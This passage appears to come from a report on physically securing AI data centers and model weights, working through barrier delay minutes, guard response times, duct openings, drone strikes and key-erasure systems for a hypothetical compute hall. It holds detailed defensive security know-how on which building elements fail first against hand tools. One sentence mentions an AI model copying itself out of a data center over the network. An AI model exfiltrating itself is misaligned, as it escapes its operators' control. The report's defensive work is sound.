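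The report's overviews of these four levels give no barrier time, tool set or response time. RAND described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. AI companies' voluntary safety policies also tied security to the attackers a model should be protected against. But RAND found that these policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures, so they offered little help in choosing a door.

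*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about buildings. It is a first draft of requirements for SL5, the highest security level, published on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. Security chiefs and engineers from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft this doesn't imply endorsement. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including construction, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

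For the building, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Every entrance needs a vestibule with interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft applies different ICD 705 rules depending on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and other threats.

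The draft sets response times for guards, but its facility and physical protection sections don't specify how long a barrier must hold or against which tools. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible outside approved containers, and within 15 minutes if it is locked inside them. A server can't run inside a locked safe, so the five-minute limit seems the natural one for a compute hall.

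A five-minute response time is demanding, but it doesn't ensure that guards arrive before attackers get in unless the barriers hold for at least as long. The U.S. Department of Defense's everyday personnel door for resisting level III attackers, who have hand and battery-powered tools, is designed to hold for four minutes. If that door were the only barrier, attackers could have a minute in the hall before the guards arrived, even if the alarm sounded at the first blow. That might be too short to steal a rack of servers but long enough to damage one.

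RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models rather than training them. They would have limited connectivity, one-way data links and restricted physical access. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them now. The published summary gives no barrier time, tool set or response time.

US government guidance doesn't yet cover the walls. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many US technical standards, covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and its power and cooling to a separate initiative. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop by NIST (2026) included a session on construction and physical security and a talk on a RAND standard for SL3, so more specific requirements may follow. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for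 AI*, a gap analysis, recommends adapting a proven set of security controls until a standard written for AI exists.

Older guidance for data centers in general is also little help in deciding how many minutes a barrier should delay an intruder. NPSA's advice, last updated in February 2023, gives no times. A standard from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2023) requires a response to unauthorized physical access in less than 60 minutes, 12 times the strictest limit in the SL5 draft. If guards took nearly the full hour, even a barrier with the State Department's longest rating would leave almost no margin.

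NPSA recommends grilles on ducts large enough for a person, but also asks owners to consider whether someone inside could pass material out through smaller ones. The usual definition of a passable opening does not cover this risk, since a drive full of model weights fits through a hole far too small to fail any State Department test. NPSA suggests a mesh over the smaller ducts, and locks and monitoring for the underground chambers where cables enter the site.

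### Intrusion without a break-in

Attackers can often reach a company's systems without going near its buildings, and a stronger door does not slow these attacks. RAND's 2024 report describes how someone breached Uber in 2022 by spearphishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people. The attacker also tricked their way past a second login check in an authentication app, and could then run code on more of the company's machines. In a breach of the retailer Target, attackers first got into the systems of a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to reach customer data.

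A leading AI developer may well guard its weights more closely than these companies guarded their networks. But the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), are also worth stealing. A person can give some of them away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Much of this knowledge is in offices and in people's heads, so a stronger compute hall would not protect it.

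Insiders such as technicians, cleaners and contractors can enter the hall legitimately, so they don't need to break in. RAND's 2024 report cites a news story alleging that a mechanic helped deliver Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, by plugging in a USB device. The SL5 draft addresses insiders with background checks, escorts and its two-person rule. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because the agents act autonomously inside the systems that defenders protect. A model that tried to copy itself out of a data center would use the network, so door ratings would be irrelevant.

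A government that attacks a compute hall may also control the guards and the police. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint, according to RAND's 2024 report. Delay is of little use when the attacker is also the only response force. Embassies face a less extreme version of this problem when a host government won't help.

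### Attacks from the air

The clearest physical attacks on data centers in 2026 were drone strikes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible.

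In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, after Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine. The Ukrainian attacks disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. One target was a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes as a campus of 1.4 million square feet (130,000 square meters). The three sites house Yandex's supercomputers, whose US-designed Nvidia chips Russia can't easily replace.

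No one had to get through a door in any of these attacks. A thick concrete roof might reduce the damage from a small drone, but a forced-entry test doesn't measure that. The power lines and cooling equipment outside would also still be exposed. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes the vulnerability to the sites' size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. For an owner who mainly fears such attacks, backups in another region will probably help more than any rated element.

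The strikes also affect how seriously to take sabotage on foot, because a state that wants to destroy a hall within range of its drones has little reason to send people with tools. But a state that doesn't want to start a war, or a group without drones, might still send people. An attack from the air can't copy model weights or plant a device, so the strikes have little bearing on the need for barriers against espionage.

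### Why hands-on access still matters

The best argument for strong walls is that physical access can defeat protections in software. According to RAND's 2024 report, someone who reaches a system can usually get meaningful access to the sensitive information on it. Encryption alone isn't enough, because during a brief visit an intruder can install something that captures passwords or keys the next time a legitimate user logs in, which can lead to a theft months later.

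AI chips don't yet close this gap. Some have "confidential computing" features, which keep data encrypted except while the chip is working on it and are meant to protect it even from the computer's operator. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attack, so the makers don't promise that these features will withstand someone who has the chip in hand. New hardware protections take years to develop, so for now the building has to provide some of the protection that the chips can't.

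Walls also make an attack riskier for whoever orders it. RAND warns that if a site is easy to break into, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk. Attacking a well-protected site takes trained people with better equipment, who are easier to trace to whoever sent them. A state willing to hire burglars might hesitate to send its own agents, so a barrier can be worth having even if a skilled team would eventually get through it.

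The cost argument is harder to judge. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, reports that physical protection accounts for 5 percent or less of the construction budget at many data centers, and sometimes less than 1 percent for major companies building at scale. The association represents companies that sell security products, so it has an interest in presenting these shares as too low. Even 1 percent of a $10 billion project is $100 million. Stronger walls might be affordable, but these figures don't show that they would be the best use of the money.

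### The case for spending elsewhere

Most data breaches involve no physical access. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 publicly reported US breaches, and almost 12 percent had some physical element. That share probably overstates how much doors matter, because a "physical element" could be a lost laptop or stolen papers. But few of the breached organizations had anything as valuable as a leading AI model in one building, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a determined state would do.

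The attackers at the top of the scale also have many options besides forced entry. The SL5 draft assumes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state. Such an adversary could recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or look for unknown software flaws. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If that is still true, strengthening the walls of a connected hall would leave such a state an easier route through the network.

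Stronger walls may not reduce the risk of theft if the attacker has a better route than breaking in. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights remotely and a 10 percent chance by breaking in, and chooses the better route. Walls that cut the break-in chance to 1 percent would change nothing, because the attacker would still choose the remote route. If better network security first cut the remote chance to 2 percent, the same walls would lower the attacker's best chance from 10 percent to 2 percent.

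Real attackers don't know these probabilities and may try both routes, so walls are useful even at a connected site. But the example suggests that at an ordinary hall with a fast internet connection, limits on outgoing data, tighter control of who can reach the weights, and a quicker guard response will often be a better use of money than a door rated to resist attack for longer. At a site built to the SL5 draft, with no connection to outside networks, breaking in would be one of the few routes left, but not the only one. An expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

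The main complication is timing, because an owner can add software controls to a finished hall but would have to shut down at least part of it to replace a light roof or move a large duct. Thiergart and colleagues count construction among the measures that owners can't add at short notice. An owner who expects to need SL5 in a few years may therefore have reason to pay for the walls first, even though they add little protection until the network is secure.

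## How would a specification in minutes for a compute hall be written?

A specification in minutes has to state what the barrier protects, who might attack it and with which tools, and how long it must hold after the alarm. This section applies the procedure in the U.S. Department of Defense manual on forced entry to a hypothetical hall. The hall's size, power and response times are illustrative assumptions, while the delay times come from the manual.

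The example hall is 40 by 25 meters and 5 meters high. Its 100 racks, the tall frames that hold servers, together draw 10 megawatts. The hall is inside a single-story building that is 120 by 60 meters and 8 meters high, with a steel-decked roof. A fence surrounds the site.

### Asset, attackers and response time

The designer first names the assets, because the manual's method protects particular things inside a building rather than the building itself. The assets in this hall are the running servers, which hold unencrypted weights in memory, and the equipment that stores the encryption keys. Attackers might also damage the transformers and cooling plant outside, but the owner will probably do better to protect those with spares and a backup site. The designer can protect every asset at the highest level that any of them needs, but according to the manual, setting a separate level for each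 usually costs less.

Suppose the owner fears that two to four people with hand tools and battery-powered grinders might copy weights, or steal or damage servers. That corresponds to threat severity level III. Level IV adds cutting torches and tools that run on gasoline or outside power. The choice of level can matter more than any later part of the specification. The manual's strongest class of vault for classified material has 8-inch (20-centimeter) concrete walls and a door that holds for 10 minutes at level III but only two at level IV. At level IV, the walls hold for 12 minutes and the ceiling for 10.

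The example allows one minute to check the alarm on camera, one minute to dispatch guards, and up to 10 minutes for them to reach the far side of the hall, so the longest response time is 12 minutes. An owner should measure the response time with drills, including some at night and at shift changes.

High protection would require more than 12 minutes of delay. Very high protection requires 25 percent more, or 15 minutes, which is the figure used in the example. The three extra minutes are a small margin, since they may have to make up for both a late alarm and a door that fails early.

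### What fails first

Before adding anything, the designer should work out what an ordinary building provides. These are the manual's delays at level III for elements that such a building might have:

| Element | Delay in minutes |
|---|---|
| Air intake without a grille | 0 |
| Gypsum-board partition around the hall | Under 1 |
| Roll-up loading door | No more than 1 |
| Roof of gravel and insulation on steel decking | 1 |
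| Sheet-metal fire exit with push-bar hardware | 2 |
| Everyday security door for staff | 4 |
| 8-inch reinforced concrete outer wall | 15 |

The partition and the loading door have published figures only for level II, so their delay at level III can't be longer.

The air intakes fail first, so the whole shell counts as zero minutes of resistance. The partition adds less than a minute, so guards who take 12 minutes to respond would arrive at least 11 minutes after the attackers reached the servers.

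Grilles on the intakes would raise the shell to one minute at most, because the roof and the loading door would still limit it. A stronger staff entrance would add nothing until the owner had dealt with the intakes, the loading door, the roof and the fire exits. The 14 spare minutes in the concrete walls, which may look like the main protection, do not increase the shell's resistance.

### Where to put the 15 minutes

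The example assigns no minutes to the site, because attackers can get past a fence in seconds, and none to the building, mainly because of its roof. Six inches (15 centimeters) of reinforced concrete on steel decking would provide 15 minutes at level III, but over 7,200 square meters it would weigh more than 2,600 tonnes. The same slab over the hall alone would weigh about 370 tonnes. The example therefore assigns all 15 minutes to the hall. The hall needs its own ceiling because attackers could otherwise enter from above through the building's roof, which would delay them for only one minute.

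The specification assigns no minutes of resistance to cages and racks inside the hall. Some fine steel meshes in the manual hold for six minutes at level III, but a cage's gate, top and floor would have to last as long, and technicians open the gates many times a day. Locks on cages and racks still help control which employees can reach which machines.

The specification must rely on sensors that cover the hall, because the hall is the outermost layer counted toward the 15 minutes. Very high protection requires two types of sensor on every approach. Motion detectors inside the hall would be of little use while technicians are working, so the sensors have to watch the walls, ceiling, doors and surrounding corridors. Alarms on the building give the guards extra time. If attackers need two minutes to get through the roof and cross to the hall, an alarm at the roof gives the guards five spare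 minutes instead of three.

Each element of the hall then needs a design and a test. USACE tells designers to define the threat first, choose the test standard that best represents it, check that the standard covers that kind of component, and list the standard in the project's door and window schedule.

| Hall element | Published design for 15 minutes at level III | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
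| Walls | 8-inch reinforced concrete | Attack on a sample panel with the chosen tools |
| Ceiling | 6-inch reinforced concrete on steel decking | The same, attacked from above |
| Staff entrance | Three five-minute doors in a row | LPS 1175 rating D5 for each door |
| Fire exits | None with exit hardware | LPS 1175 rating D15 with the exit hardware fitted |
| Equipment door | 6-inch-thick door of steel plate and concrete, rated 30 minutes | LPS 1175 rating D15 |
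| Pipes and cables | Each opening smaller than 96 square inches | Measurement after installation |

At the entrance, three of the manual's five-minute doors in a row provide 15 minutes of resistance in total, but three of its everyday four-minute doors provide only 12, which leaves no margin. The walls of the vestibules between the doors also have to be strong enough that attackers can't bypass a door by breaking through them.

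None of the published tests matches the chosen attackers exactly. The State Department's test simulates a mob, and its public descriptions don't mention battery grinders. LPS 1175 includes them from category D, but that category uses only one attacker. Category F uses two attackers and heavier tools, so an F15 door would be adequate but might be hard to find. An owner could instead pay for a category D test with a second attacker. This would probably be worth paying for on the doors, because some of the manual's figures predate modern battery tools.

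### Air, pipes and power

An embassy needs fresh air for people, while a compute hall has to get rid of as much heat as it uses power. If outside air does the cooling, the airflow Q that carries away heat P is:

Q = P / (ρcΔT)

Here ρ is the density of air, c is its specific heat, and ΔT is how much the air warms as it passes through the servers. For 10 megawatts and a rise of 15 °C, the hall needs about 550 cubic meters of air per second. At a speed of 2.5 meters per second, that flow requires 220 square meters of intake area and at least as much exhaust area. Keeping each intake passage below the 96-square-inch threshold would require about 3,600 passages.

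Grilles are an alternative. The strongest grille in the manual at level III has half-inch steel bars spaced 2¼ inches (57 millimeters) apart in both directions. It holds for nine minutes, so the hall would need two in a row. If the spacing is measured from center to center, the bars block about 40 percent of the opening. The intake would have to grow from 220 to about 360 square meters to keep the same open area, and the fans would still have to overcome the extra resistance to airflow.

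The U.S. Department of Defense manual also lists a sheet-metal duct 36 inches wide and 20 feet tall (0.9 by 6 meters) as providing 14 minutes of delay at level III, presumably because moving and working inside it is slow. But the same manual describes sheet-metal ducts as no significant barrier, so a designer shouldn't count those minutes without a test.

Liquid cooling removes most of this problem. Water that warms by 10 °C can carry away 10 megawatts at about 240 liters per second. Three supply pipes and three return pipes, each about 20 centimeters across, can carry that flow at the same 2.5 meters per second. Even with 3 centimeters of insulation, each pipe needs a hole of only about 530 square centimeters, below the threshold of 619 square centimeters. Some server parts still heat the air, but cooling units inside the hall can transfer that heat to the same water. Six holes are much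 easier to protect than thousands of air passages, so the choice of cooling system may affect the barrier's resistance more than the choice of door.

Power comes in through cables or busways, which are enclosed metal bars that carry large currents, and the openings for them can also stay below the threshold. The manual recommends that cable sleeves and trays have upward angles and sharp turns where practical, which suits flexible cables better than rigid busways.

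### Doors, exits and constant changes

Racks arrive by truck, and commercial vehicle doors are weak barriers. At levels IV and V, the manual's solution is to separate the vehicle area from the asset, use it for detection, and start counting delay at the next barrier. The same layout works at level III. The loading dock stays outside the hall's barrier, and racks enter the hall through a separate equipment door that opens only from inside.

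The equipment door has to admit a rack but not a truck, so it can be an oversized swinging door. USACE suggests using these in place of vehicle doors, or seeking a separate bid for a door that the manufacturer will design and test for the project. The second option needs a long lead time.

Fire exits are harder to specify. The manual calls for at least two exits from any vault larger than 1,000 square feet (93 square meters), and the example hall is more than 10 times that size. A light exit door with a stronger barrier farther inside can work where the asset has its own room, but technicians in a compute hall work among the racks and have to get out from inside the barrier. Every exit must so open immediately from the inside while resisting forced entry from the outside for 15 minutes. The owner needs to find a tested product before fixing the number and position of the exits, and to involve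 the fire authority early, as the Singapore Police Force also recommends.

A compute hall that meets its rating when it opens may lose it at the first refit. An embassy may keep the same doors and walls for decades, but a compute hall's equipment changes with each generation of chips. Contractors bring in heavier racks, widen doorways, and drill holes for new pipes and cables. A specification should therefore require someone to approve, measure and record every new opening, and to close the old ones with material as strong as the wall.

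The Singapore Police Force also warns that guards may take longer to intercept attackers at a large site. The Yandex campus at Kaluga covers about 130,000 square meters. If it were a square, each side would be 360 meters long, and a guard running around the outside at 3 meters per second would need four minutes to get from one corner to the opposite one. That is a third of the example's response time, so a second guard post might be cheaper than concrete and doors that resist attack for four more minutes.

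### Building, room or rack?

Inner layers have less surface to harden. The example building has 10,080 square meters of wall and roof, and the hall has 1,650 square meters of wall and ceiling. A room for the encryption keys, 5 by 4 meters and 3 meters high, has 74. If hardening cost an extra $1,000 per square meter (an invented figure), the total would be about $10 million for the building, $1.7 million for the hall and $74,000 for the key room, excluding doors and other openings.

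A small room can protect the keys, stored copies of the weights, and the equipment that controls outgoing data, which may be enough for an owner who fears only the theft of stored weights. It can't replace the hall's barrier, because weights in use are spread across the memory of servers throughout the hall.

Modular vaults, which builders assemble from panels, look well suited to such a room. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, they can cost up to 50 percent less than poured concrete, weigh up to 70 percent less, and go up in hours. At level III, the manual rates the vaults at 15 minutes or more, but it rates the Class 5 vault door they have to use at 10. In an otherwise ordinary hall, an attacker could therefore get through the door before a 12-minute response arrived. A surrounding layer that held for five minutes would bring the total to the 15-minute target.

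The published figures for these vaults are also inconsistent. Another table in the manual lists four minutes for a Class 5 vault door at level II, which conflicts with the figure of 10 minutes against better tools. The 10-minute figure is probably more reliable, since the rules for weapons storage also use it for a Class 5 armory door. At level IV, modular vaults provide only minimal delay according to one paragraph, but their lightweight panels provide at least 15 minutes according to another. An owner should ask the maker for the test report on the whole vault, including its door.

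The cabinets inside the hall can also be hardened to protect computers while they run. NAVFAC's *Class 5*, a product sheet from the US Navy's facilities engineering command, lists approved cabinets for classified systems. They provide 10 man-minutes of protection against forced entry, which two people might use up in five minutes. According to the Defense Department's manual, Class 5 containers provide that delay only at level II and none at higher levels, so they would add no delay in the example.

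The cabinets would also be poorly suited to AI servers. The larger model for standard 19-inch equipment has a shipping weight of 1,590 pounds (720 kilograms) and holds 26 rack units, a little over half the height of many server racks. The highest minimum airflow NAVFAC lists is 400 cubic feet per minute per fan, for a wider model. At that rate, a fan removes about 3.4 kilowatts of heat if the air warms by 15 °C, so a 100-kilowatt rack would need about 30 fans.

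Such a cabinet is much better at stopping quiet tampering. It is rated to resist covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, both of which mean getting in without obvious damage. An owner who fears a hidden device more than a break-in might put a few network and key-storage machines in these cabinets and leave the AI servers in ordinary racks.

### Erasing the keys on alarm

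The 15 minutes are based on the assumption that only guards can stop the theft of weights. If an alarm can make the weights unusable before guards arrive, the barrier needs to last only until the weights are unusable. Let E be the time from the alarm until no usable copy or key remains in the hall. To prevent data theft, the delay left after the alarm, D − t, must be at least E instead of the response time.

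Suppose a sensor takes five seconds to report an attack, a guard takes 60 seconds to confirm it on camera, and the system takes 10 seconds to erase the keys and cut power to the servers. Memory chips can hold data briefly after losing power, especially when cold, so the owner allows another 45 seconds. E is then two minutes, and with the same 25 percent margin, the required delay falls from 15 minutes to two and a half. The everyday four-minute door would pass, but the one-minute roof and the open air intakes would still fail.

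Erasing the keys works only if every stored copy in the hall is encrypted and the attackers can't get the keys elsewhere. The owner needs a backup key at another site to restart the service, so that site needs protection too. Erasure also doesn't help if nobody detects the attack, such as when a technician plants a device.

It does not stop attackers from stealing or damaging servers, so the guards' 12 minutes still matter for protecting the hardware. An owner who wants to protect both the servers and the weights still needs a barrier that meets the longer requirement of 15 minutes. The saving applies only to an owner who can accept losing some hardware but not the weights.

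False alarms are the main cost of an erasure system. In an invented example, each erasure stops the hall for eight hours and each hour of service is worth $25,000, so six false alarms a year cost the owner $1.2 million. If a theft would cost $1 billion and erasure lowers its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $1 million a year, and the system isn't worth having. With only one false alarm a year, the cost falls to $200,000 and the system is clearly worth having. It may therefore be worth paying for a stronger barrier that gives a guard a minute to check the camera before erasure starts.

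The U.S. Department of Defense describes the same tradeoff for barriers such as foam and smoke, which guards or sensors release during an attack. A system that reliably activates in a real attack is also more likely to activate by mistake. Barriers also respond differently to a power failure. Magnetically held fire doors close, while the security shutters in the department's manual stay open. A key-erasure system that acts whenever it loses its signal is harder to disable, but any wiring fault can shut down the hall.

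Saboteurs could exploit this by setting off the alarm on purpose. A staged response would limit the damage. An alarm at the fence or the building could block large outgoing transfers, which is easy to reverse, and only a confirmed attack on the hall would trigger erasure of the keys.

Foam and smoke themselves are less suitable. Sticky foam can kill, so the manual restricts it to places where guards may use deadly force. Smoke that hides the racks from intruders would also pass through the servers' fans and might trigger the fire suppression system.

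### Cost, guards and false confidence

The strongest argument against such a specification is that it is expensive and covers only one kind of attack. In the example, the invented $1.7 million for walls and ceiling is probably small beside the price of servers that draw 10 megawatts. But that figure leaves out the doors, stronger foundations, testing time, and the inconvenience of passing through three doors several times a day. The cost is also much higher in an existing building, where the structure may not bear a heavy ceiling. It seems reasonable for a new, liquid-cooled hall that will hold very valuable model weights, but hard to justify for an ordinary air-cooled one.

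A specification copied from an embassy would also list the wrong tools, which is a good reason not to copy the State Department's ratings. Resistance can still be specified in minutes, because the owner can name the tools, as the example does, and review the list every few years as tools improve.

A more serious problem is that the Defense Department's method assumes a response force that can defeat the attackers, but private guards in many places have little more power to use force than any other citizen. At level III the manual's attackers carry no weapons, so several unarmed guards might be enough. At level IV the attackers may have guns, so the response time should run until armed police arrive. If that takes 25 minutes, very high protection requires just over 31 minutes of delay, far more than the example hall provides.

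A single number can also make managers overconfident. The protection a "15-minute hall" provides depends on the attackers' tools, working sensors and punctual guards, not only on the building. The specification can reduce this risk by stating the assumed attackers alongside the minutes and by requiring regular drills. If a drill takes 14 minutes instead of 12, the hall no longer meets the rule for very high protection, even though the building has not changed.

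### Who already specifies minutes?

The US government has set protection times for computer enclosures since at least 2004. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* (2004), the federal specification for the cabinets described above, requires individual cabinets to protect against unauthorized entry for stated periods, but it does not cover halls.

Singapore's guidelines come closer to a specification for a whole facility. The Singapore Police Force wants a minimum delay for each critical asset. The guidelines apply to high-risk buildings in general, so an owner could use them for a data center. They are less strict than the example, because the delay has to exceed only the shortest possible response time. The guidelines also set a minimum of 150 millimeters of reinforced concrete for walls around critical rooms. In the Defense Department's charts, concrete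 of about that thickness provides at most 7.5 minutes of delay at level III.

Guidance written for data centers is less specific, and NPSA's advice gives no times. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Rajic (2026) urges policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centers.

Operators can already buy rated parts. The trade magazine Professional Security carries a manufacturer's description of steel data center doors tested to standards including LPS 1175. Some operators may also have set resistance times in minutes for whole halls without publishing them, since a list of barrier times would help an attacker.
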